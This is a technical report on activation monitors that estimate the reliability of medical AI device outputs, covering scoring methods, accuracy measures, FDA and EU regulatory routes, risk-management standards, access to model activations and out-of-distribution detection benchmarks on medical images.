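# Runtime activation monitoring inside regulated medical AI devices

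## What an activation monitor is and how medical AI devices are regulated

An activation monitor is software that reads a neural network's internal values while the network runs and estimates how likely its output is to be unreliable. It is a form of runtime monitoring, which means checking a system during everyday use rather than in a test laboratory. Researchers have built such monitors for image classifiers and language models. In medicine, an image classifier may flag bleeding on a head scan, and a language model may talk with a patient about insulin. A mistaken output can lead to a missed diagnosis or a wrong dose, and the person relying on it often has no quick way to check it.

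Medical AI software usually needs clearance or certification before a manufacturer may sell it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices in the United States, and Regulation (EU) 2017/745 (the EU MDR) governs them in the European Union. No known FDA or EU document mentions activation monitors by name, so a manufacturer has to work out how the general rules for medical software apply to them.

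### From an input to a score

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic arranged in layers. In the plainest kind of layer,

h = max(0, Wx + b),

where x is the list of numbers coming in, W and b are weights that training has fixed, and h is the list going out. The numbers in h are activations. The weights stay the same from one patient to the next, while the activations are new for every input.

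Suppose a hospital sends one slice of a head CT to a device that detects bleeding. The slice arrives as a grid of 512 by 512 brightness values. The early layers of the device's neural network compute activations that respond to edges and patches of texture, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. The last layer before the output might hold 2,048 numbers that summarise the slice. The network uses those numbers to compute a single score, say 0.93 for "bleeding", and the radiologist sees only the score or a flag derived from it.

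The monitor copies the 2,048 numbers and runs its own calculation on them, such as a feature-distance score, which measures how far this scan's activations are from those of the training data. If the slice came from a type of scanner absent from the training data, the distance may be large even though the network gave the slice a high score of 0.93. A large distance means that the input is unlike the training data, or out-of-distribution, but it does not prove that the output is wrong.

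When a patient types "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?", a language model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of several thousand numbers. Every layer updates these lists, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. For a 20-token prompt, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token produces about 2.6 million list entries before the first word of the answer appears.

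A monitor usually needs only a small part of this. It may read the 4,096 numbers that belong to the last token of the question in one middle layer, and read again at each token of the answer. Many monitors then apply a probe, a small classifier that in its simplest form is one line of arithmetic:

s = σ(w·h + c),

where w and c are the probe's own weights and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Developers set w and c by training the probe on earlier answers that experts have marked right or wrong. A score of 0.82 then means that the activations resemble those that accompanied wrong answers. It amounts to an 82% chance of error only if the developers have also calibrated the probe, that is, checked its scores against observed error rates.

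The monitor returns a number for both the scan and the question, and a threshold determines whether that number triggers a case alert. A manufacturer can also pool a month of scores from one hospital and raise a drift alarm if they shift. The monitor does not provide a corrected answer, and the score alone gives the clinician no indication of what went wrong.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

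The usual accuracy measures are calculated from a table of counts. The invented figures below are for a device that processes 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong.

| | Output wrong | Output correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alerts | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Monitor stays silent | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs that trigger an alert, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of correct outputs that trigger no alert, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that point to an error, here 40 of 135, or about 30%, and the other 95 alerts are false alarms.

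Positive predictive value depends heavily on how often the device errs. If the device got only 10 scans in 1,000 wrong and the monitor kept the same sensitivity and specificity, the monitor would raise 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, and its positive predictive value would fall to about 7%. The people who answer the alerts therefore see a larger share of false ones when the device is more accurate, even though the monitor is the same.

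All three figures apply to a single threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all thresholds. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random wrong output higher than a random correct one. The example contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one wrong and one correct output, and an AUROC of 0.85 would mean that the wrong output scored higher in 85% of them. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not account for how rare errors are, so a monitor can have a high AUROC but a low positive predictive value.

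These measures describe the monitor. The bleeding detector has its own sensitivity, which is the share of bleeds it finds, and the two sensitivities are easy to confuse in a regulatory file.

### When software is a medical device

Whether software is a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intends it for. US law covers products intended for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease, and the EU definition adds prediction and prognosis. Regulators call this purpose the intended use (in the EU, the intended purpose) and look for it in labels, instructions and marketing claims. For example, a network that groups photographs of skin by colour in a photo album app would become a medical device if a company sold it for finding melanoma.

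Congress has excluded some health software from FDA regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, lists software that provides administrative support, encourages a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease, serves as electronic patient records, or stores, transfers or displays certain data. Some clinical decision support software is also excluded if, among other conditions, it makes recommendations to a health professional who can independently review their basis. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly does not qualify for this last exclusion, so the bleeding detector is a device. A chatbot that a company markets to patients for treatment advice very likely is too.

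### Routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk), and the class largely determines the route to market. Most AI devices are in Class II and take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already lawfully on the market. To qualify, the product must share the predicate's intended use. Its technology must also match the predicate's or differ only in ways that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

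UpDoc, a diabetes app, is a recent example. The FDA (2025) cleared it on 23 December under file number K253281, with an older insulin-dose calculator called d-Nav as the predicate. Both products calculate the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes under a plan that a clinician sets. Unlike d-Nav, UpDoc lets patients enter data by voice or chat and records symptoms. The company submitted software, cybersecurity and usability testing, and did no clinical testing.

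If a new kind of device has low or moderate risk and no predicate, its manufacturer can make a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to create a new classification. The best-known AI example is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease without a physician reading the image. A De Novo device can serve as the predicate for later 510(k) submissions, which makes authorisation easier for similar products. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, applies to Class III devices and requires clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

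The routes differ in time as well as in evidence. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide, the FDA usually decides a 510(k) within 90 days and aims to decide a De Novo request within 150, counting only days under review. The median AI clearance in 2025 took 142 days from submission. Under any route, a manufacturer can also ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists later changes the manufacturer may make without a new submission.

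The EU has no central agency that clears devices. The EU MDR sorts devices by risk into Classes I (lowest), IIa, IIb and III (highest). Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally falls in Class IIa or higher. For these classes, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices before sale. For most Class I devices, the manufacturer declares conformity itself.

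### Risk management under ISO 14971

Manufacturers in the United States and Europe organise their safety work around ISO 14971, the international standard for risk management of medical devices. The standard defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes someone to a hazard. Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm.

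This hypothetical example is based on UpDoc's public description, not the company's risk file. Suppose the conversational part of a diabetes app records spoken blood glucose readings as higher than the patient said. The false reading is the hazard. The hazardous situation occurs when the app calculates a dose from that reading and the patient receives the instruction. The harm is dangerously low blood sugar.

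The manufacturer estimates the risk, compares it with acceptance criteria it set beforehand, and reduces it where necessary with risk control measures. Under ISO 14971, safe design takes priority, followed by protective measures in the device or its manufacture, and then warnings, instructions and training. UpDoc's public summary describes protective measures such as limiting a dose adjustment to 20% in either direction unless the clinician specifies otherwise. The app also locks and directs the patient to medical care when the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover. The risk that remains after all measures is called the residual risk, and the manufacturer has to evaluate it again.

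We can infer from these definitions that an activation monitor becomes a risk control measure once the manufacturer relies on it to reduce a hazard. ISO 14971 then requires the manufacturer to verify that the monitor is in place and works, and to check whether it introduces new hazards, such as clinicians trusting every output that doesn't trigger an alert.

### How many AI devices the FDA has authorised, and how many are generative

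The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices held 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, with the latest decision dated 29 June. Laurent's *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026) classifies the entries by submission number as 1,553 510(k) clearances, 40 De Novo authorisations and 21 premarket approvals. IntuitionLabs counted 42 decisions in the two decades to 2015 and 335 in 2025 alone, and radiology accounts for three quarters of those so far in 2026.

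The FDA compiles the list by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and warns that it is not comprehensive. The total also counts authorisations rather than products, and one product may have several. An academic review that Laurent cites found 736 unique devices among 1,016 authorisations up to 2024.

Sources disagree on whether any of these devices contains a generative model, one that produces text or images. On 25 June 2026 UpDoc (2026) announced FDA clearance for the first software device "that uses patient-facing large language models". Two weeks earlier, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative device. After the FDA published a discussion paper on generative devices in August, a spokesperson for its parent department told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had still not authorised one. The MedTech Dive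 article quoted UpDoc's chief executive but did not mention the clearance.

The FDA's files do not resolve the conflict. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for K253281 describes cloud software made up of a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" and a "Clinical Service", with insulin instructions that follow from parameters the clinician sets. Later changes under the PCCP must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose. Neither this summary nor the clearance documents mention a language model.

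Two outside analyses are consistent with these files. *The Weekly Inference*, from the law firm Steptoe, describes a language model that handles the conversation around a locked dosing algorithm. The consultancy Innolitics reached a similar view in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), but was unsure whether the June announcement concerned K253281 or a newer clearance. Both relied on the company's statements and the public files, so neither is independent confirmation.

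The department may count a device as generative only when the model produces the regulated clinical output, which would make its statement consistent with UpDoc's. No public FDA statement confirms this. The FDA has cleared an app whose maker says that language models talk to its patients, while fixed rules set the dose, but this does not show that the FDA has authorised a generative model to decide treatment.

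Even in the narrow design, the language model can cause harm, because a correct formula applied to a misheard reading gives a wrong dose. Innolitics therefore identified extracting and routing the right facts as the main source of language-model risk. An activation monitor in such an app would have to cover that step.

Other generative products are at earlier stages or outside the review system. MedTech Dive reported that tools that draft radiology reports have received breakthrough designations, which speed up FDA review but do not authorise a sale. An FDA pilot exempts some products from premarket authorisation while their makers collect data. One of these is a voice agent from Limbic that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. Dexcom added generative wellness advice to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 and said this needed no submission. IntuitionLabs does list a 2026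 clearance for Aidoc software that triages scans using a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which a company builds a device, though such models need not be generative.

Public files reveal little about which devices already contain an activation monitor. The FDA's two documents on UpDoc disclose none, but they also don't name the model behind the conversation, so the omission is weak evidence that UpDoc lacks a monitor. In a passage that IntuitionLabs quotes, the FDA cautions that public summaries leave out most of what an application may contain. In its notes to the *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, the agency encourages manufacturers to include enough information in those summaries for it to identify devices with language-model functions. It is still unclear whether any other authorised device discloses an activation monitor. Finding out would require searching the summaries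 one by one, and even if the search found none, manufacturers could have described monitors only in their confidential submissions.

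## Deciding where the monitor sits and who can reach the model's activations

An activation monitor can run inside the device, where it can act before anyone uses the output, or in the manufacturer's quality system, where it works on stored records. A hospital can also run one alongside a device it has bought. The location determines which rules apply and whether an alert can still help the patient whose case triggered it. Access limits the choice of location, because most organisations that use or build on a commercial model cannot read its activations.

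### Inside the device

A monitor inside the device is device software. The main standard for developing such software is International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) 62304. *Medical device software* (IEC, 2015), an amendment to the standard, applies it to software that is itself a medical device or an integral part of one. The manufacturer therefore has to specify the monitor, test it, control its versions and investigate problems with it, as it does for the rest of the product. The standard does not cover validation of the finished device, so following it does not show that the monitor helps patients.

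The amount of documentation depends on the software's safety class. In the simplified definitions of the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, Class A means that no injury is possible, Class B that no serious injury is possible, and Class C that death or serious injury is possible. Class A requires little more than written requirements, system tests and a controlled release. Class B adds the software architecture and further testing, and Class C adds the detailed design. A head CT device that misses a bleed could contribute to a death, so its software is probably Class C. A low error rate does not lower the class, because the manufacturer has to assume when classifying the software that it will fail.

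According to the Johner Institute, a component that monitors another component of the same software system can serve as a risk control measure but cannot reduce the safety class. Only a measure outside the software system can do that, such as a user who checks the values or a second, independent system on its own hardware.

A monitor moved to a separate server still gets its input from the network it is checking, which weakens any claim by the manufacturer that the monitor is independent. If the device sends activations from the previous patient's scan, the monitor may return a reassuring score based on the wrong patient's data. A checking system that starts from the original image avoids this problem, but it does not read the device's activations.

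These rules will probably stay in force for some time. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the 2006 standard with its 2015 amendment was still current and that a second edition might not appear until 2029. The consultancy expects the new edition to have two classes instead of three.

Risk management under ISO 14971 adds a separate set of duties. Van Vroonhoven (2022), in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*, a white paper for the British standards body BSI, counts alarms as protective measures. A monitor that raises case alerts fits that description. Safe design takes priority over protective measures, so the manufacturer should first ask whether a design change would remove the hazard. If a diabetes app mishears spoken glucose readings, for example, it could take them directly from the glucose meter, which would remove the need to monitor that step.

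If the manufacturer does rely on a monitor, it can test the effect with an optional breakdown of risk that van Vroonhoven describes:

P = P1 × P2,

where P is the probability of harm, P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that this situation leads to harm.

The invented device from the previous section gets 50 of 1,000 scans wrong, and its monitor flags 40 of those errors. We assume that every uncorrected error creates a hazardous situation and that the radiologist corrects no errors without an alert. Without the monitor, P1 is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. If the radiologist corrects every flagged error, 10 errors remain and P1 falls to 1%. If the radiologist corrects only half of the flagged errors, 30 remain and P1 is 3%. The monitor's sensitivity is 80% in both cases, so sensitivity alone cannot prove that the risk control works. The manufacturer also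 needs evidence of how people respond to alerts.

The monitor can create risks of its own, which the current edition of ISO 14971 addresses in a separate clause, 7.5 (ISO, 2019). In the same example, 95 false alarms could delay the reading of other scans. Van Vroonhoven also points out that using a single measure to control two independent risks may be unacceptable when the manufacturer evaluates all the remaining risks together. This could apply to a monitor used for both unfamiliar scanners and subtle bleeds, because one software fault would remove both protections.

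ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), technical specification ISO/TS 24971-2, explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. It does not add to that standard's requirements, according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026). The specification excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, so it covers the bleeding detector but not a diabetes app whose conversation runs on a language model. The app's maker must still follow ISO 14971 if it claims conformity with it, but without this guidance.

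### In the manufacturer's quality system

A manufacturer can instead collect activations from devices in use and analyse them later, for example once a month for each hospital, so that its quality staff can look for drift. This cannot protect the patient whose scan produced the activations, because the clinician has usually acted on the output before the analysis. The manufacturer should not list it as a protection against an individual wrong result.

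Different validation rules apply to software that manufacturers use in production or quality management. Manufacturers must validate this software for its intended use under the FDA's quality system regulation. Since 2 February 2026, that regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems. The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued a day later, recommends matching the validation effort to the risk. This approach extends to AI tools in the quality system. The guidance does not cover validation of device software, for which the FDA refers manufacturers to its older *General Principles of Software Validation*.

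The FDA calls a function a high process risk if its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. Its examples include software that automates surveillance or trending of data the manufacturer considers essential to device safety. Software that only records data for later review is generally not high risk. By this reasoning, a drift monitor is high risk if the manufacturer depends on it to discover that a device has become less accurate. The manufacturer could justify less testing for a monitor that supplements regular expert review of random cases.

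Human review of the monitor's reports doesn't necessarily lower the risk. In one FDA example, software orders manufacturing materials and a qualified person checks the materials before use, so a mistaken delivery should not compromise safety. A quality engineer reading a drift report, by contrast, sees only what the monitor calculated and may have no other sign of drift that it missed.

The device also has to save the activations before anyone can analyse them. At four bytes each, the 2,048 activations for a CT slice take up about 8 kilobytes. For a language model with 4,096 activations per token, one layer's activations for a 300-token answer take up about 2.5 megabytes at two bytes each. The code that copies and exports these values runs inside the device, so we can infer that IEC 62304 applies to that code even though the analysis happens elsewhere. If the manufacturer starts sending hospitals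 warnings about individual patients, the analysis itself probably becomes a device function.

### In the hospital

A hospital may want its own monitor because it knows its scanners and patients better than the manufacturer does, or because the device has none. The monitor's intended use determines whether it is itself a medical device. The US analysis below uses the general definition of a medical device because the FDA has no known rule for hospital monitors.

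Suppose a radiology department builds a dashboard showing that the share of scans flagged for bleeding has risen from 8% to 14% in a month. The department uses it to decide whether to call the manufacturer. That is closer to managing a service than to diagnosing a patient, so one can reasonably argue that the dashboard is not a medical device. If the same software labels one patient's result "low reliability", the radiologist will use that label in making a diagnosis, so the software is probably a device. It is even more likely to be one if it hides the result or sends the patient for another scan.

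The exclusion for clinical decision support software is unlikely to cover a monitor that reads activations from scans, because those activations come from image analysis. A monitor for text recommendations to clinicians might be more likely to qualify. But if it showed only a score, such as 0.82, the clinician would have nothing to review, and independent review is among the criteria that Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes.

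A company that sells such a monitor to hospitals is its manufacturer, and a hospital that builds its own may also take on that role. Article 5(5) of the EU MDR exempts hospitals from most of the regulation's requirements for devices that they make and use only in-house. Among other conditions, the hospital must have a suitable quality system, justify not using an equivalent product on the market, and not transfer the device to another legal entity.

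Hospitals may also take on more monitoring. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA asked in an August 2026 discussion paper how manufacturers, clinicians and health care institutions should divide the work of monitoring generative devices after sale. The paper does not assign hospitals any new duty.

### Who can read the activations

A hospital usually sees only what a commercial device displays, such as a flag, a marked image or a report. The activations exist briefly in the device's memory or on the manufacturer's servers. To extract them without the manufacturer's help, the hospital would have to alter the software, and it would then no longer be using the product the FDA cleared.

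A device's public files may not reveal what kind of model it contains. *Foundation Models in AI SaMD*, a review by the consultancy Innolitics of software sold as a medical device, lists imaging products whose FDA summaries use generic language while their makers advertise foundation models. One is Annalise Enterprise, which analyses more than 120 findings and was cleared by the FDA in March 2026. Its parent company has launched a foundation model called Harrison.rad.1. This does not prove that the cleared product contains the model, and a hospital cannot tell from the summary whether it does.

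A hospital without access to the model's activations can still check its outputs, for instance by comparing them with those of several other models. It can also pass the same scans through a separate network that it controls and measure how unusual they look there. This may detect an unfamiliar scanner, but it gives little information about how the commercial device processed the image.

A manufacturer that rents a foundation model has a similar problem. It sends text through an interface and receives text back, sometimes with token probabilities. The supplier's computers hold the activations and ordinarily discard them. MedTech Dive reported that reliance on third-party models could make it hard for device developers and the FDA to know how the underlying model works.

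The most direct solution is an open-weight model, which the manufacturer can download and run on its own computers. The manufacturer can then read activations at every layer and keep the same version for as long as it likes, but it also has to secure and document the model. Under IEC 62304, an open-weight model would probably count as software of unknown provenance, a category for components that were not made for the device or whose development records are missing. If the developer has not published the training data, a feature-distance score has to use a reference set that the manufacturer collects, such as several thousand conversations from its own app.

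Under a contract for internal access, the supplier keeps the model. It might return the activations from an agreed layer with each answer, or install the model in a secure environment that the manufacturer can inspect. The contract would have to specify the layer, the model version, and what happens when the activations don't arrive. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's advice to developers and users of generative tools, recommends reviewing version control, audit rights, update notices, incident response and contingency plans. A manufacturer using a probe needs the update notices because a new model version can change what the activations mean and make the probe's old weights useless.

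The supplier could also run the monitor itself and return only a score. This keeps its model confidential and spares the manufacturer the engineering work. But the supplier may have trained its monitor to detect something else, such as requests for dangerous information, in which case a low score would be no evidence that an insulin dose is correct. The manufacturer would need to test the score on its own adjudicated cases and repeat the test when the supplier changes the monitor. The FDA allows manufacturers to use validation work by suppliers and cloud providers for quality-system software, but that allowance does not cover a monitor that acts as part of the device.

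The manufacturer, not the supplier, remains responsible for the device under all of these arrangements. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports the FDA's position that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, not just the foundation model. A contract can determine who pays after a failure, but the manufacturer still has to show the FDA that its device is safe and effective.

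The FDA has also raised the possibility of using AI to supervise AI. According to the law firm WSGR, the agency asks in the discussion paper whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could help with monitoring after sale and how manufacturers should evaluate these agents. The FDA does not propose an answer. An activation monitor might count as such an agent.

### The Foundation Model Device Master File

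The same discussion paper contains an idea for giving reviewers more information about rented models. A model's developer could voluntarily submit a Foundation Model Device Master File to the FDA, and a device manufacturer could refer to it with the developer's permission. The agency would keep the contents confidential. Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to an arrangement for drugs, in which the maker of a gel capsule gives the FDA proprietary information it does not want to share with the drug company.

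The FDA already runs a master file system for devices. The FDA's *Device Master Files* page explains that the supplier submits its documents, receives a reference number, and gives its customer a letter of authorisation to include in the customer's own submission. FDA staff can read the file even if the customer never sees it. The supplier should notify customers before it changes the product, and it cannot withdraw its authorisation after the FDA has used the file to approve a customer's application.

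For foundation models, the file could describe the architecture, the origin of the training data, known failures, results for different patient groups, safety measures, update commitments and whether audit logs are available. Hall Render stresses that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use.

A master file could help the FDA review a monitor, but it would not supply the activations the monitor needs to run. Federal regulations define a master file as "a reference source that a person submits to FDA", according to the eCFR, the online edition of those regulations. A monitor needs the current patient's activations in time to issue an alert, and a master file is a collection of documents that contains no activations from patients the device has yet to see. An audit log would not provide them either, unless it recorded activations as well as requests and answers.

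The file would be most useful for a monitor that the supplier runs. The supplier could give the FDA the monitor's design, training data and test results without revealing them to the manufacturer. This appears possible under the current system, which has no fixed content requirements and accepts data from non-clinical studies. The manufacturer would still have to verify the monitor's effect in its own device, and it could not do so by citing evidence it cannot read. It would need separate tests whose results it can keep in its risk management file.

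Suppliers may see little reason to take part. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the FDA on their "limited incentive to disclose". The consultancy thinks openness could attract device makers as customers, though it sells services to such companies and has an interest in easier clearance. It also says FDA minutes from one of its 2024 pre-submission meetings suggested a master file for a model used as a component of another company's device.

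The proposal has no legal force. The FDA's page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as a basis for discussion and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers. Comments closed on 19 October 2026. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, although the FDA approved some early change control plans before it had published guidance on them. A manufacturer designing a device now should not assume that its supplier will have a foundation model file for the FDA to consult.

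### Matching the placement to the access

The table applies these rules to common situations. The entries for hospitals and for monitors run by suppliers are inferences from general requirements.

| Device type | Access available | Placement | Regulatory consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging device with the manufacturer's own network | Live activations | Inside the device | IEC 62304 applies. The manufacturer must show under ISO 14971 that the monitor reduces risk and adds no unacceptable risk. |
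| Imaging device with the manufacturer's own network | Stored activations | Manufacturer's quality system | The manufacturer validates the monitor as quality-system software. It cannot count the monitor as protection for the patient in the log. |
| Language-model device with open weights | Live activations | Inside the device | The duties are the same as for an imaging device, but ISO/TS 24971-2 does not apply. The manufacturer also documents and maintains the model. |
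| Language-model device with a contract for internal access | Activations from agreed layers | Inside the device or in the quality system | The placement determines the validation rules. The contract should cover model versions, update notices and missing data. |
| Language-model device with a monitor run by the supplier | Score only | Inside the device, through the supplier's service | The manufacturer tests the score on its own cases and remains responsible for the device. A master file could inform the FDA's review. |
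| Language-model device with an ordinary rented interface | Text and perhaps token probabilities | No activation monitor on the rented model | The manufacturer needs other risk control measures, such as fixed dose limits or output checks. |
| Commercial device in a hospital | Outputs pooled across many patients | Hospital dashboard without activations | The dashboard is probably not a device if staff use it only to manage the service. |
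| Commercial device in a hospital | Individual outputs, or activations if the manufacturer supplies them | Hospital tool that flags individual results | The tool is probably a device, and its maker may take on a manufacturer's duties. |

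## Choosing a monitor for imaging devices

A manufacturer that can read its imaging network's activations must still choose which layer to read and how to compute a score from it. Most research on medical images concerns feature-distance scores. Developers can set these up with ordinary training images, whereas a probe, a common choice for language models, also needs examples of wrong outputs. However, a large distance from the training images does not prove that an output is wrong.

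### Measuring distance from the training data

The most common feature-distance score is the Mahalanobis distance. To set it up for the head CT device, the developer picks a layer and runs every training scan through the network. An image layer usually produces many small grids of numbers, one for each pattern the layer responds to. The developer averages each grid into a single number, as described in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2023). With 2,048 grids, each scan becomes a list of 2,048 numbers.

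The developer then stores the mean of these lists, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each activation, and the other entries record which activations rise and fall together. For 2,048 activations, Σ has about 4.2 million entries and takes up about 17 megabytes. When a new scan arrives, the monitor reads its activations, h, and computes

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

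Suppose that a layer has only two activations, which vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25 in the training data. The formula then reduces to

D² = (h₁ − μ₁)² / 4 + (h₂ − μ₂)² / 0.25.

A scan that differs from the mean by 2 along the first axis scores 4 / 4 = 1. A scan that differs by 2 along the second axis scores 4 / 0.25 = 16. The shifts are the same size, but the second is much more unusual because the training activations vary less along that axis. If the training activations follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them score below 6, so a threshold of 6 would pass the first scan and flag the second.

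Developers usually store a separate mean for each class, such as "bleeding" and "no bleeding", and use the distance to the nearest one. They also need plenty of training scans, because with fewer scans than activations, Σ has no inverse and the distance can't be calculated unless the developer simplifies the matrix.

The method assumes that the activations for each class are normally distributed and, in its standard form, that all classes have the same spread. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested 44 networks trained on everyday photographs and found that many did not meet these assumptions. In one such network, images with small activations scored as familiar regardless of their content, which helps explain why the method often misses plain black images. Dividing each activation vector by its length before computing μ and Σ consistently improved detection. *Toxicity Assessment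 in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) applies the same correction to tissue slides and measures the distance only to the predicted class.

A nearest-neighbour score measures how far a new scan lies from the most similar training scans, without assuming a particular shape for the data. The device therefore has to store the training scans' activations. *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) notes that privacy, ownership and the size of the data often rule this out. Storing only the mean and covariance of the activations avoids this problem but loses detail.

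A residual-subspace score measures only how far the new scan deviates along directions in which the training data barely varied. In the two-activation example, it would ignore the first axis. ViM, a variant, combines this residual with the network's output scores. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) trains a small network to compress and reconstruct the activations, then applies the Mahalanobis formula to the reconstruction errors.

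The usual baseline for all of these is a confidence-based score, which relies mainly on the network's output. The simplest such score is the highest class probability, and a low value triggers an alert.

### Test results on medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 methods of detecting out-of-distribution images on three medical benchmarks built from 14 datasets. The first benchmark's network classified cells in tumour slides, the second's recognised instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and the third's distinguished Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing on brain MRI. The paper ranked the methods by how well they detected near out-of-distribution images, which resemble the training data but differ enough to make the network's output doubtful. Examples include other tumour types, other surgical instruments and brains with stroke damage.

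| Method | Reads | Tumour slides | Surgery videos | Brain MRI | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, many layers (MDSEns) | Activations | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| ViM | Activations and outputs | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Residual subspace | Activations | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer before the output | Activations | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
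| Nearest neighbour | Activations | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Highest class probability | Outputs | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Methods that use only activations did best as a group, averaging AUROCs of 0.66, 0.71 and 0.92 on the three benchmarks. Methods that use only outputs averaged 0.56, 0.49 and 0.52, close to chance. The order tends to reverse on everyday photographs, so a manufacturer should not pick a method from a general ranking.

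The surgery benchmark shows how output scores can fail to flag unfamiliar inputs. The network gave its "grasper" label an average probability of 79% on familiar images, but 94% when it applied the label to robotic instruments from operations on pigs. A monitor that looks for low confidence would have rated the unfamiliar instruments as safer.

The top score of 0.96 also warrants caution. MDSEns combines distances from many layers, and the researchers tuned the weights on examples of unfamiliar images, which a manufacturer may not have. It also uses early layers, where a change of scanner or stain is easiest to detect. It separated one tumour type almost perfectly when the species, scanner and hospital had also changed, but did much worse on another type when the scanner and hospital were the same. Gutbrod and colleagues concluded that much of the method's success comes from differences in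 how the images were made.

Other studies also found that detection is harder when the unfamiliar condition is closer to the familiar ones. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from networks that distinguish two common lung cancers. The Mahalanobis distance reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.95 in five comparisons on slides of cancers from other organs, but only 0.72 to 0.80 on other lung conditions, including rare cancers. Their method, which compares each slide with written descriptions and one example slide per diagnosis, scored 0.87 to 0.98 on the same lung conditions.

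Di Salvo and colleagues tested nine methods on skin images, with moles and melanomas as the unfamiliar group, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.59. Their own method had the highest average across all five tests, 0.860, but this was only slightly above the normalised Mahalanobis distance, which averaged 0.853.

The choice of network made a larger difference. On tumour slides from the same benchmark, Di Salvo and colleagues obtained 0.84 with the normalised Mahalanobis distance, against 0.63 for the last-layer version in *OpenMIBOOD*. Di Salvo and colleagues used activations from a general-purpose image network, whereas *OpenMIBOOD* used those from the network that classified the cells. Training for a narrow task may discard information that would reveal an unfamiliar slide, although normalisation could explain part of the gap. A manufacturer could add a general-purpose network to detect such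 slides.

### The Invisible Gorilla effect

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe a weakness in monitors similar to one seen in a well-known psychology experiment, where many people counting basketball passes failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit. They tested 40 methods on 7 benchmarks and labelled the colours of ink marks, colour charts and other artefacts in 11,355 images.

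For the skin benchmarks, networks were trained to tell malignant from benign lesions on images without artefacts such as ink. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black, although one would expect black ink to stand out more against a reddish-brown lesion. Its AUROC was 0.77 for red ink and 0.64 for green, purple and black ink together.

The red-ink result comes from only 22 images, and repeating the test with 25 trained networks did not add any. The colour charts are a larger sample, with about 950 charts in colours similar to the lesions and 1,190 in other colours. There the AUROC fell only from 0.967 to 0.954. With digitally recoloured charts, the AUROC values were 0.961 and 0.938, so the effect remained but was much smaller than with ink.

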